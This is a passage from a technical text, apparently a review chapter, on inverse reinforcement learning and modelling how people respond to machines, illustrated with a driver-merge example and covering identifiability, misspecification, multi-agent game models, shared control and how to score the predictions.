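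The equation also shows that behaviour alone doesn't determine the rewards. In the merge, it gives two numbers, −2.20 after a wait and 0.41 after a nudge, but there are four unknown rewards, one for each combination of state and action. The analyst made up for the missing information by assuming that only delay and conflict matter. Those two features can reproduce any pair of yield rates, so the perfect fit is no evidence that they are the right features.

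The overall scale of the reward is also unknown. Van der Laan and colleagues set the factor on entropy to 1 because it can't be distinguished from the size of the rewards using the records. Suppose the weights for night-time drivers were −0.55 and −1.30. These drivers might care half as much about delay and conflict, or they might care just as much and have shocks twice as large. Either way, they dislike one conflict as much as 2.4 seconds of delay.

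Potentials are another source of ambiguity, as the anchoring example showed. A related ambiguity arises when the reward depends on what happens after an action. The earlier drivers lost 1 unit per second of delay and 6 per conflict, and 27% of them kept speed when the machine nudged half the time. If drivers instead lost 3 units for keeping speed, whether or not the machine then nudged, they would behave identically, because only the average loss affects their choice. If the machine nudged in a quarter of encounters and drivers knew it, 62% of the first group would keep speed, but still only 27% of the second.

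Predictions for states that nobody visited, such as wet roads if the log contains none, depend entirely on the assumption that the weights fitted on other states still apply.

### Delay or yielding

In every recorded encounter, yielding causes a delay of exactly 2 seconds. A weight of −1.10 per second of delay therefore gives the same predictions as a weight of −2.20 per act of yielding. Both weights match the moments and give the same log-loss.

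Now suppose the designers make the machine clear the lane faster, so that yielding costs 1 second.

| What drivers dislike | Yield after wait | Yield after nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Delay (−1.10 per second) | 25% | 82% |
| Yielding (−2.20 each time) | 10% | 60% |

Other weights also fit the records, provided that the yielding weight plus twice the delay weight equals −2.20. For example, drivers could enjoy being courteous, at +1 per yield, and dislike delay more, at −1.60 per second. The model would then predict 35% and 88%.

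A program given both features will still return one answer. With equal slack on the two moments, the penalty on large weights favours delay, because the weight on delay has size 1.10 and the weight on yielding has size 2.20. If the analyst had recorded delay in minutes, its weight would be −66 and the penalty would favour yielding. The prediction for the faster machine would therefore depend on the unit of time.

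A small number of encounters of a different kind would show whether drivers dislike delay or dislike yielding, which a million more of the same kind would not. For example, the machine could nudge 50 times with the 1-second delay. About 41 drivers should yield if they dislike delay and about 30 if they dislike yielding, a gap of roughly three standard errors.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas raised the general problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). People's choices depend on the policy they face, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another. The share of drivers who ease off early could change in this way because it depends on how often drivers expect a nudge. Economists who accept Lucas's critique try to estimate preferences, which they expect to stay the same when the policy changes.

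Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world. Because the tax had varied so little, researchers could not tell from past sales how people would respond to a lower one. Kenneth Gillingham, Rust and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and used them to simulate alternative taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on fuel could make most Danes better off, raise revenue and cut emissions.

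A reward function avoids the critique only if its features are the things people care about. If drivers dislike delay but the reward function penalizes yielding, its predictions will fail under the faster machine, just as those from the table of frequencies do.

Some predictions are the same for every reward that fits the data. Rawat and Rust cite work by Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues that identifies important classes of such predictions. The table below shows several cases for the merge, assuming the exponential model is correct.

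| Change | Do all rewards that fit agree on the response? |
|---|---|
| Yielding earns a bonus of 1 reward unit | Yes: 23% yield after a wait, 80% after a nudge |
| Drivers can no longer ease off early | Yes: at the merge, still 10% and 60% |
| The machine nudges more often, and drivers respond after seeing its move | Yes: still 10% and 60% |
| The machine nudges more often, and drivers choose before its move | No |
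| Yielding costs 1 second | No |

The first two hold because the change doesn't alter the transition probabilities, so potentials still cancel. But the bonus has to be in reward units, so a designer who offers money would need to know how much money one unit is worth.

As van der Laan and colleagues proved for anchors, the choice among rewards that fit the behaviour equally well doesn't affect comparisons of policies in the same environment, but this isn't guaranteed when the environment changes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that after any change in the transition probabilities or the discount factor, those rewards can differ in the new environment as much as any two rewards can. This holds even with unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose.

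An extreme reward shows why a tiny change is enough. Suppose drivers who keep speed gain 1,000 units if the machine nudges and lose 1,006 if it waits. At a 50% nudging rate, the average loss is 3, so this reward fits the 27% who keep speed. At 51%, the average becomes a gain of 17, and the model predicts that almost everyone keeps speed. The theorem allows every reward function, including ones like this that nobody would propose for real drivers. A short list of sensible features rules out most of the extreme cases but leaves open the choice between delay and yielding.

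### Narrowing down the reward

Finding an action whose reward is credibly known can narrow the possibilities. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang of readers of serialised fiction, who can stop at any chapter. The study set the reward for stopping to zero, assuming that a reader who stops gets nothing further from the story. This assumption is more plausible than any similar one about the merge, because a driver cannot leave the encounter.

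Another way is to observe people in more than one environment. According to Rawat and Rust, Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determine the reward up to a constant. With finite data, the estimate is much more precise when the environments differ more. Suppose 1,000 drivers face a machine that nudges half the time, another 1,000 face one that nudges a quarter of the time, and both groups know their machine's rate. If the true loss from a conflict is 6 units, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.4. It rises to about 2 if the second machine nudges 45% of the time instead.

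In the merge example, designers could deliberately vary the nudging rate and the delay while collecting records. Varying the nudging rate helps only if drivers learn what the rate is, but they can often see how long yielding will take.

Models of preferences have passed some demanding tests. Rawat and Rust report that Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin, and later Lee and colleagues, fitted models to the control groups of field experiments and accurately predicted how the treatment groups would change their behaviour. These results show that the approach can work when its assumptions are roughly right, but they don't show how often the assumptions are.

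### Mistaken assumptions about the person

So far we have assumed that the exponential model is correct and that the only difficulty is choosing among rewards. In an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, Steinhardt and Evans discuss what happens when the analyst is wrong about the person's options, information or long-term plans.

The first check is whether people had the options the model assumes. Suppose 10 of the 20 drivers who went after a nudge were too close to stop. Of the 40 who had a choice, 30 yielded, which is 75%. The correct conflict weight is then −3.30, not −2.60, because the analyst treated drivers who couldn't stop as if they had chosen not to. If the machine signalled earlier, so that everyone could stop, 75% would yield, but the model would predict 60%.

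The estimated weights can be wrong when people lack information. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café without knowing it has closed. An analyst who assumes that people know everything relevant would infer that this person wanted a walk. At the merge, drivers' choices depend on how often they think the machine nudges. Suppose it nudges half the time but drivers think it nudges a quarter of the time. If their true losses are 1 unit per second of delay and 6 per conflict, 62% keep speed. An analyst who knows the delay loss but assumes drivers' beliefs are accurate will estimate the conflict loss at 3, half its true value. Once drivers learn the real rate, only 27% will keep speed, but the model will still predict 62%.

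Long-term plans make people's goals even harder to identify, because a model that is wrong about the goals can still predict most of the actions. If a person spends 99 days on dull work to achieve something on day 100, a model in which they enjoy dull work predicts their actions correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that describes the goal better may improve the average log-loss only slightly, and small errors elsewhere in that model can cancel the improvement.

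Steinhardt and Evans also ran IRL on an invented procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and does it on the last day. A rational person would do it on the first day or not at all, since the only effect of waiting is a slightly smaller reward. After six days, a model that assumes optimal choice with some noise assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring about the paper. When she finished it, the model attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly its starting value. A second model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting (a tendency to give extra weight to the immediate present), never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

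### Learning the biases from the same records

The second model worked because its builders already suspected what kind of bias Alice might have. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that people's biases and rewards cannot be learned together from behaviour without further assumptions.

The merge records have at least three explanations. Drivers may dislike delay and conflict and usually choose the better action. They may enjoy both and usually choose the worse action, which amounts to reversing the signs of the weights and of $\beta$. Or they may want nothing and follow a habit of yielding 10% and 60% of the time. Each explanation pairs a reward with a rule for turning rewards into behaviour, and each fits the records perfectly. As Skalse and Abate summarise the result, a learner that prefers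 the simplest pair will always face degenerate solutions of this kind.

The first two explanations make identical predictions in every situation, including the slower nudge, because the two reversals cancel. An analyst who only wants to predict behaviour need not choose between them. The choice matters for a machine designed to please drivers, which would do the opposite of what they want if its designers adopted the second explanation. New data can test the habit explanation, which predicts that 60% still yield to the slower nudge, unlike the other two.

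One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to accept the extra assumptions and choose ones that hardly anyone would dispute, such as that people usually avoid collisions on purpose. Another is to study cases where the reward is already known. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players, whose reward can safely be assumed to be winning the game. With the reward fixed, the researchers could infer the servers' beliefs about where to serve, and concluded that distorted beliefs explained their suboptimal play. Designers could similarly give people in a driving simulator a stated goal and payment and measure their biases, but they would then have to assume that the same biases apply on the road.

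In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps but, according to Skalse and Abate, ran into significant practical difficulties.

### How much error the model tolerates

If some misspecification is unavoidable, the analyst needs to know which errors are harmless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) use a strict standard that requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true one. For the causal-entropy model, they prove that the only harmless error is a wrong weight on entropy, which multiplies every reward weight by the same factor and so leaves the ranking unchanged.

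The Boltzmann model does better under a weaker standard, where the inferred reward only needs to have the same optimal policies as the true one. It meets this standard for any behaviour in which every action has some chance of being chosen and the best action is always the most likely. The causal-entropy model does not, because it can predict that the best action is less likely than another. Suppose easing off delays the driver by only 0.9 seconds, a loss of 0.99 units. Keeping speed loses 1.10 units even if the driver chooses perfectly afterwards, so easing off is better. But the causal-entropy model predicts that 55% of drivers keep speed, because doing so preserves a later choice and the model adds the entropy of that choice to the value of keeping speed.

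Both models require the right discount factor and transition probabilities. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that, in the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in either can make the inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true one. The distance between the two rewards can reach about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank policies the same way. Skalse and Abate had earlier expected small errors to do little harm, but left the question for later work.

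The paper proves a similar result for small errors in the observed behaviour. Drivers who yield 51% of the time prefer yielding, and drivers who yield 49% of the time prefer going. The distance measure ignores how strong a preference is, so it treats these two groups as opposites. The difference between them hardly matters for predicting behaviour, but it matters more to someone who wants to know what drivers prefer. In the merge, the observed 60% after a nudge has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so 50 encounters do not firmly establish that drivers would rather lose 2 seconds than have a conflict.

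These are worst-case results, and like the result on new environments, they mostly allow the reward to be any function. The paper notes that restricting the set of rewards might avoid some of these results, if the true reward remains in the set. Choosing features restricts the set in this way, but the analyst doesn't know whether the restricted set includes the true reward.

### Simulated people with known biases

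Experiments can show what happens in more typical cases. Nobody knows a real person's true reward, so Chan, Critch and Dragan (*Human irrationality*, 2021) simulated people whose rewards and biases they chose. They created each bias by changing one part of the equation for optimal planning. Some simulated people looked only a few steps ahead, some were too optimistic, and some overestimated their control over chance events. The main tests used 20 random environments with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible rewards.

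When the researchers inferred rewards as if these people were Boltzmann-rational, the results were often very poor, and sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial beliefs about the reward. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to do much better than the Boltzmann assumption. Even mistaking one type of short-sightedness for the other (steep discounting or a limited planning horizon) gave better results than assuming none.

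The researchers fixed $\beta$ at 10, which put the Boltzmann model at a disadvantage. An analyst who fitted the scale could have treated some of the bias as extra noise. The experiment also measured how well the method recovered the reward, but a model with the wrong reward may still predict the next action well in familiar situations.

Chan and colleagues also found that biased people can reveal more about their rewards than rational people, if the analyst models the bias correctly. In a simulated driving task with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever reward they had, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about it. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed something about their reward.

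Noise in people's choices can be informative for the same reason. Perfectly consistent drivers at the merge would have shown only that a conflict is worse than 2 seconds of delay. The real drivers' inconsistency lets the analyst estimate how much worse, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the exponential formula describes the variation in their choices.

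## Modelling two parties who respond to each other

In every fit so far, the machine was part of the driver's environment. Drivers might know how often it nudged, but its program did not account for what they were likely to do. Once the designers use a response model to decide when the machine nudges, its actions depend on predictions of what drivers will do. A driver who thinks the machine will yield has a reason to go, and a machine programmed to avoid conflicts is more likely to wait if its model predicts that drivers will go.

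Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, models the interaction as a two-player game. The machine chooses a sequence of actions $\mathbf u_R$ and the person a sequence $\mathbf u_H$. Their total rewards, $R_R(x,\mathbf u_R,\mathbf u_H)$ and $R_H(x,\mathbf u_R,\mathbf u_H)$, depend on the starting state $x$ and both sequences. Neither party necessarily knows the other's reward. Because the full game is hard to solve, researchers usually replace the person in it with a simpler model.

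### From ignoring the machine to playing a game

The simplest assumption is that people act as if the machine were doing nothing. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, make it for a robot arm that helps a person who is steering it with a joystick. A user with goal $g$ gives input $u$ with probability

$$\pi(u\mid x,g)\;\propto\; e^{-Q_g(x,u)},$$

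where $Q_g$ is the cost of reaching the goal from here without help. This is cheap, since the analyst fits one person at a time and needs no machine policy. The modelled person reacts to where things are now but not to what the machine is doing or is about to do.

A more ambitious assumption is that the person wants exactly what the machine wants. Planning then becomes a single optimisation over both parties' actions:

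$$(\mathbf u_R^*,\mathbf u_H^*)=\arg\max_{\mathbf u_R,\,\mathbf u_H} R_R(x,\mathbf u_R,\mathbf u_H).$$

People soon depart from such a plan, so the machine has to replan from wherever they are. Dragan reports an online study in which 234 participants solved travelling-salesman problems with a robot avatar, dividing up a set of targets to visit them all as quickly as possible. A "Fixed" robot computed the best joint plan at the start and followed its part whatever the person did. A "Reactive" robot made a new joint plan each time the person reached a target. Teams finished significantly faster with the Reactive robot, and participants preferred it, especially at the beginning. The study is better evidence for replanning than for the assumption of a shared goal, because the task gave both parties the same goal.

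A variant keeps the shared goal but assumes the person is short-sighted. At each step, the person takes the action with the highest immediate reward given the machine's action, and the machine accounts for this when it plans. In Dragan's example, people take a mug from a robot with whatever grip is most comfortable, even if they will have to twist an arm to put the mug on a shelf. The robot can hold the mug so that the most comfortable grip also works for putting it on the shelf.

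On the road, the parties have different goals. The next assumption gives the person a separate reward and treats the machine's plan as settled:

$$\mathbf u_H^*(\mathbf u_R)=\arg\max_{\mathbf u_H} R_H(x,\mathbf u_R,\mathbf u_H).$$

This is a best response, meaning that the person maximizes $R_H$. The designers can learn $R_H$ beforehand by IRL, as Dragan and co-workers did for a driving simulator. Replacing the maximum with probabilities proportional to $e^{R_H}$ gives a maximum-entropy model. In the merge example, this is the response model fitted earlier, because the driver sees the nudge and then reacts.

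Over a longer encounter, $\mathbf u_R$ includes moves that the machine has not yet made, so the formula assumes that the person knows the machine's plan. Among the drivers described earlier who lose 6 units per conflict, 73% ease off when they know only that the machine nudges half the time, but 98% do if it announces a nudge. The best-response model therefore suits a machine that announces its moves and then makes them. The model also leaves out the person's attempts to influence the machine, such as speeding up to discourage a nudge.

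The most ambitious choice is to model each party as responding to the other and solve for an equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither party can gain by changing only its own. Dragan gives three reasons for avoiding this model: computing an equilibrium is intractable in realistic tasks, there are usually many equilibria when the rewards differ, and people don't make everyday decisions this way.

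The merge shows the second problem. Suppose both parties must commit at the same moment. The driver has the fitted weights, and the machine loses 2 units if it waits, 6 if there is a conflict, and nothing if it nudges and the driver yields. There are then three equilibria. In the first, the machine nudges and the driver yields. In the second, the machine waits and the driver goes. In the third, the machine nudges 85% of the time and drivers yield 67% of the time.

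| Assumption about the driver | What the analyst must know | Predicted yielding when the machine nudges |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the machine | How drivers value delay | 35% |
| Shares the machine's goal | The machine's reward | 100% |
| Best response to a visible nudge | The driver's reward | 100%, or 60% with exponential choice |
| Full game, both commit at once | Both rewards, and which equilibrium | 100%, 67% or 0% |

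The 60% matches the records by construction, but planning with one of the other rows can lead to a worse choice of action. A machine programmed to assume a shared goal would always nudge and predict no conflicts. Since 40% of drivers would go anyway, it would lose 2.4 units on average, compared with 2 if it waited.

Randomness in people's choices can reduce the number of equilibria. If both parties choose by the exponential formula, each taking the other's probabilities as given, this game has only one equilibrium, in which drivers yield 11% of the time and the machine nudges 3% of the time. Economists call this a quantal response equilibrium. Randomness does not always leave a single equilibrium, however. Multiplying all the rewards by five makes both parties more consistent, and the game again has three equilibria.

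### Fitting several people at once

A designer who knows the machine's program can fit one driver's weights in the usual way, by treating the machine as part of the random environment. The same would work with several other agents if their policies were known. It is harder when an encounter involves several people whose policies are all unknown, such as two drivers and a cyclist. Ziebart and colleagues treat this case as a Markov game, an MDP with several agents, in which the agents take turns and each has a reward that is linear in its own features.

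Fitting both parties' policies together loses the convexity that made the single-agent problem tractable. A moment such as mean conflict depends on the probability that one party nudges multiplied by the probability that the other goes. For one person, working with the probabilities of whole action sequences restored convexity, but this fails for two people who choose independently. Suppose that in one model the first party always nudges and the second always yields, and in another the first always waits and the second always goes. Neither model produces conflicts, and neither does the average of their joint distributions, which gives each outcome half the time. But no pair of independent policies can produce that averaged distribution. If each party independently chose each of its two actions half the time, they would conflict a quarter of the time.

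Ziebart and colleagues note that the joint problem is convex if all agents share one reward function. Without that assumption, they fit the agents in a cycle. They hold the current estimates of the other policies fixed, fit one agent, and move on to the next:

$$\hat\pi_i \leftarrow \arg\max_{\pi_i}\; H(\pi_i)\quad\text{subject to agent } i\text{'s moments, given } \hat\pi_{-i}.$$

Here $\hat\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' estimated policies. These estimates are poor early in the cycle, and agent $i$ may be unable to reach its observed moments against them. The method therefore matches the moments that agent $i$'s recorded actions would produce if the others behaved as currently estimated. The cycle can settle on an inferior solution, and a different starting point may give different weights. The method was accurate enough for the causal model to perform best in the simulated pursuit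 game, where the agents knew one another's rewards and policies, as the method assumes.

### Regret in place of optimality

A traffic light produces the averaged distribution, half "nudge and yield" and half "wait and go". Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium if nobody who sees their own signal would gain by disobeying it. Allowing this kind of coordination makes the set of possible joint distributions convex again, and Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell built a method on correlated equilibria.

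The method replaces optimality with regret. A deviation is a rule for changing one's action, such as "whenever I would have gone, yield instead", and a player's regret is the average gain from the best deviation. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013), in *Computational Rationalization*, require the predicted joint distribution $\hat\sigma$ to have no more regret than the observed one, $\sigma$, whatever the players' reward weights $w$ may be:

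$$\text{Regret}(\hat\sigma\mid w)\le \text{Regret}(\sigma\mid w)\quad\text{for every } w.$$

That is infinitely many conditions, but they reduce to a finite set. Let $r_f(\sigma)$ be the average change in each feature that deviation $f$ would cause. The conditions hold exactly when each $r_f(\hat\sigma)$ is a weighted average of the observed lists $r_g(\sigma)$, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest of its parts under any weights. These constraints are linear, and the distributions that satisfy them form what the paper calls the inverse correlated equilibrium polytope. Maximising entropy over it gives

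$$\hat\sigma(a)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\sum_f \theta_f\cdot r_f(a)\Big),$$

where $a$ is a joint action and each deviation has its own list of multipliers $\theta_f$. Joint actions that someone would regret are improbable. The observed players need not be in equilibrium themselves. If they are within $\varepsilon$ of one, so is the prediction, and the usual guarantee on worst-case log-loss carries over.

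The guarantee concerns only regret, so the fitted distribution can include outcomes that never occurred in the demonstrations. In Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell's *Inverse Correlated Equilibrium for Matrix Games*, two drivers meet at an intersection. Each driver loses 10 units in a crash and gains 1 by driving through while the other stops. In the demonstrations, one driver went 60% of the time, the other went the remaining 40%, and they never crashed. In the fitted distribution, they crash in about 4% of encounters and both stop in 30%. This distribution still has low regret, because it is an equilibrium to within about 0.04 units.

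Predicting crashes that didn't happen is a serious fault in a response model. The 2013 paper's remedy is to match each player's average utility features as well as limit regret. Here that would mean matching the drivers' average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, which only a distribution with no crashes can reach.

Waugh and colleagues first tested the method on simulated rush-hour traffic, with seven drivers who each chose among four routes, giving over 16,000 possible outcomes. The method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations, and counting frequencies became more accurate only after about 10,000. Their theorem gives a far more conservative figure for the method, requiring about 475 observations to keep errors in regret within a tenth of the maximum when there are four features and 84 possible switches of route. They then tested the method on changed versions of the game, which added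 a road, added a driver, made fuel matter more or put roadworks on the main route. Its log-loss in these new games ranged from 2.97 to 3.48, compared with 3.35 to 4.18 for a logistic regression on the same features and about 2.7 for the true distribution.

The method's gains were smaller in tests on real decisions. In one data set of 30,000 observations, groups of four students repeatedly decided whether to enter a market in which each entrant's payoff fell as more people entered. With the game's expected payoff as the only feature, the method beat logistic regression at every sample size. Adding summaries of earlier rounds narrowed the gap, and logistic regression then did better on small samples. Features describing what had just happened apparently captured much of the strategic behaviour, so they are worth trying before a game-theoretic model.

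The other data set covered six hotel chains opening and closing hotels in 40 Texas counties over 15 years. Compared with simple frequencies, logistic regression reduced log-loss by 2.6%, single-agent maximum-entropy IRL by 4.3% and the regret method by 6.3%. All three were equally good at predicting whether any chain would act in a given quarter, so the regret method's advantage came entirely from predicting which chain would act.

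In these games, all players choose once, at the same time. Modelling a merge with several rounds of edging forward and slowing down would require an extension to sequential games, which Waugh and colleagues leave to later work.

### One distribution over everyone's paths

People walking toward each other adjust continuously, and it is often unclear who is responding to whom. Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this question by modelling the whole encounter at once. Their outcome $x$ is a "composite trajectory" made up of the paths of all the pedestrians and the robot, and its probability has the usual exponential form. The features are sums, over everyone present, of travel time, squared speed, squared acceleration, and closeness to obstacles and to one another.

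Two people can pass on the left or on the right, so a single-peaked distribution would again favour a compromise between the two, in which they collide. Kretzschmar and colleagues therefore divide the composite trajectories into classes by the side on which people pass each other and each obstacle. A second maximum-entropy model gives the probability of each class. Its features include the side on which people pass and whether someone walks through the middle of a group. The researchers estimate moments by sampling paths separately within each class, so the sampler never has to cross the improbable regions between classes. The number of classes grows exponentially with the number of people and obstacles, so in practice they keep only the classes built from each person's few shortest routes.

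The robot finds the most likely composite trajectory from the current situation, which gives both a prediction for the pedestrians and a path for the robot. The model adds everyone's discomfort into one sum, so it is a probabilistic version of the shared-goal assumption. Kretzschmar and colleagues acknowledge that the model assumes cooperation, which they consider reasonable in an ordinary office but not in an evacuation, where each person pursues their own escape.

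### Seeing a move and making it

A designer needs to know what people will do if the machine takes a particular action. A joint distribution describes only which actions occur together, so it may not be enough to predict this.

Suppose that in 100 corridor encounters, the robot and the person both kept right 90 times and both kept left 10 times. If the person watched the robot and copied it, people will also keep left when the robot is programmed to always go left. But if the robot waited for the person's first step and copied that, people will still step right, into the robot's path, 90% of the time. The joint distribution is the same in both cases, so a planner that looks up the most likely encounter in which the robot goes left will predict smooth passing in both.

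Making the robot go left is an intervention, which differs from conditioning on the logged encounters where it went left. If the log records the order of events, the designer can predict the result of an intervention with the causally conditioned probability $P(h_{1:T}\,\|\,m_{1:T})$, which leaves out the machine's old policy.

Even when the order of moves is known, a shared cause can make one party seem to influence the other. In 10 of the 100 encounters, for example, a wet patch on the right may have sent both parties left without either copying the other. If the robot's sensors detected the patch but the log omits it, the robot's move will seem to cause the person's. The prediction is valid only if the history includes everything that influenced both parties. Designers have an advantage over most social scientists because they can inspect the robot's program and list every input it acted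 on. They can also have the robot choose its side at random in some encounters. Nothing else influences the robot's choice in those encounters, so the frequency with which people go left after the robot does is the effect of the robot going left.

### Learning from encounters the machine is part of

Most of these methods learn from records and plan afterwards. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, combine the two for a learner whose reward may differ from the other party's in any way. Let $\theta_l$ and $\theta_e$ be the parameters of the reward functions attributed to the learner and to the other party, whom the paper calls the expert. The problem has two levels:

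$$\min_{\theta_l} f\big(\theta_l,\theta_e^*(\theta_l)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta_e^*(\theta_l)=\arg\min_{\theta_e}L(\theta_l,\theta_e).$$

The lower level is maximum-likelihood IRL. The learner acts, watches how the expert responds, and fits the expert's reward to those encounters by minimising $L$, the log-loss plus a penalty on large parameters. The upper level adjusts $\theta_l$ to minimise $f$, the negative of the learner's own true reward. Changing the learner's behaviour changes the encounters and therefore the estimate of the expert's reward, and the upper-level gradient has to include that indirect effect. Mao and colleagues approximate it by perturbing all the parameters together in a random direction and its opposite. The computation for one update then grows in proportion to the length of an encounter instead of its square. They prove that the average squared gradient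 shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ updates, so the method approaches a point where small changes no longer help, though not necessarily the best point.

In four simulated environments, the method's final rewards were within 5% of those of a benchmark that knew both true reward functions. The table gives the learner's reward in two of these environments.

| Method | Robot and simulated human navigating | Cooperative StarCraft task |
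|---|---|---|
| Benchmark that knows both rewards | −20.2 | 19.0 |
| Bi-level method | −21.1 | 18.9 |
| Assumes a shared reward | −54.2 | 18.9 |
| Standard IRL, from encounters with the learner's initial behaviour | −101.5 | 17.6 |

Assuming that the parties shared a reward made the results much worse if their rewards differed, but did no harm otherwise. The last row most closely matches the situation of designers who have a log of past encounters, because the method there learned from how the expert had responded to the learner's old behaviour.

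The scores come from policies that were computed for both parties using the learned rewards, so they do not measure success with real people. The formulation also assumes that each pair of reward functions produces one joint policy, but a game like the simultaneous merge has several equilibria, so the analyst would need another rule to choose among them. Each upper-level update also requires new encounters, which are quick to generate in a simulator but slow to collect on a road.

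Modelling each pair of people is infeasible in very large groups, but it may be unnecessary. A driver choosing a route, for example, responds to how crowded the roads are and hardly at all to any one other driver. A mean-field game replaces the other people with a distribution $\mu$, the share of the population in each state. In equilibrium, each person's policy is optimal given $\mu$, and $\mu$ is the distribution that results when everyone follows that policy.

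*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* fits such a model by holding the population at its observed distribution $\mu_E$. Among policies that match the observed moments, it chooses the one with the highest causal entropy that also keeps the population where it is:

$$\mu_E(x')=\sum_{x,a}\mu_E(x)\,\pi(a\mid x)\,p(x'\mid x,a,\mu_E).$$

Fixing $\mu_E$ from the data removes the products of unknown policies, and the dual problem is convex again for rewards linear in the features. In two simulated examples, malware spread and consumer choice, the recovered policies closely matched the demonstrated ones.

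This approach assumes that everyone is interchangeable, that the population has already settled into a stationary equilibrium, that its long-run behaviour does not depend on where it started, and that the analyst knows $\mu_E$ and the moments exactly. These are strong assumptions. Holding $\mu_E$ fixed is also valid only while fitting the reward. One driverless car won't alter a city's traffic, but a fleet might, and the analyst would then have to compute a new equilibrium from the fitted reward.

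### When the machine helps with the person's own action

In shared control, both parties control the same device. In Javdani and colleagues' system, a user steers a robot arm by joystick while the robot adds its own movements. The robot isn't told which object the user wants, so it keeps a probability for each goal and updates it by Bayes' rule. It then chooses the movement $a$ that minimises the expected remaining cost, $\sum_g p(g)\,Q_g(x,u,a)$, with $Q_g$ now including the robot's movement. This lets it help while the goal is still uncertain, for example by moving toward all the objects at once.

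The arm's motion is a treacherous kind of evidence. Suppose the robot gives one cup a probability of 60% and starts to move toward it while the user does nothing. If the robot treats the arm's motion as the user's choice, and each step favours that cup by a factor of 1.5, then after five steps the probability is 92%. The user has contributed nothing to this. Javdani and colleagues call it positive feedback and prevent it by counting only the joystick inputs:

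$$p(g\mid u_{1:t},x_{1:t})\;\propto\;p(g)\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(u_k\mid x_k,g).$$

But the inputs depend on the help. The model predicts inputs as if the robot were not helping, while the planner, for simplicity, assumes that the user will stop steering and let the robot finish. Ten people, all with experience in robotics, used the system to pick up three objects. Some behaved much as the planner assumed, letting the arm do most of the work and occasionally correcting it. In all three trials, one person never pushed in one particular direction because the robot always supplied that movement. Others pushed against the help, which suggests that the robot's cost function did not describe how they wanted to move.

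On average, participants finished faster and with less joystick movement than with an older system that helped only once it was confident of the goal. They also felt less in control and tended to prefer the older system, though that preference was not statistically significant. In a harder task, spearing food with a fork, users preferred the new system. So the robot's help can be useful even when its model of the user is plainly wrong in places, partly because people compensate for the robot's mistakes.

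Javdani and colleagues point to work by Nikolaidis and others that gives each user an "adaptability", the tendency to change goals in response to the robot, and estimates it during the task. That model is more general, but computationally intractable for continuous movements. A smaller change is to include the robot's help in the history on which each predicted input depends, so that a lack of input becomes evidence about the user's goal. In the original model, the goals' probabilities stay the same when the user does nothing. Suppose users correct an arm heading for the wrong cup in 80% of steps and one heading for the right cup in 10%. A single step without a correction then multiplies the odds that the arm is heading for the right cup by 4.5, which raises a probability of 60% to 87%. To estimate those two rates, the analyst needs records in which the arm sometimes headed for the wrong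 cup.

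## Testing the predictions

A response model can reproduce every chosen moment and still predict people badly, so the analyst has to test its predictions on encounters that were not used to fit it. The result depends on the score used and on how the test encounters differ from those used for fitting.

### What each score measures

Log-loss is the basic score for a model that gives probabilities. In the merge, the fitted predictions of 10% and 60% have an average log-loss of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for predicting 50% every time. No model that uses only the machine's action can do better than 0.50 on these drivers in the long run, because that is the entropy of their choices. A good model of erratic people can therefore have a higher log-loss than a poor model of predictable ones, so log-loss is useful only for comparing models tested on the same encounters. On 100 new encounters, the two-feature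 model's advantage of 0.15 over the delay-only model would have a standard error of about 0.05.

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the action predicted to be most likely is the one that happened, so it ignores how confident the predictions were. Suppose a second model predicts that 1% of drivers yield after a wait and 99% after a nudge. In both models, going is more likely after a wait and yielding is more likely after a nudge, so both are right 75% of the time. But the second model's log-loss is 1.16, much worse than a coin toss, because 40% of drivers go after a nudge and the model gave that a 1% chance. A designer who relied on it would expect almost no conflicts.

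A model is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. The delay-only model is perfectly calibrated across all drivers, since it always predicts a 35% chance of yielding and 35% of them yield. But its prediction is off by 25 percentage points after either a wait or a nudge. The analyst should therefore check calibration separately for each of the machine's actions.

For continuous movements, many studies report trajectory error, the distance between the predicted path and the actual one. This score can favour a path that nobody takes. If cyclists pass an obstacle equally often one metre to its left and one metre to its right, a predicted path straight through the obstacle is always off by one metre, while a predicted path on the left is off by either zero or two metres. The average error is the same for both, but the average squared error is half as large for the path through the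 obstacle.

### Predicting the movement and predicting the goal

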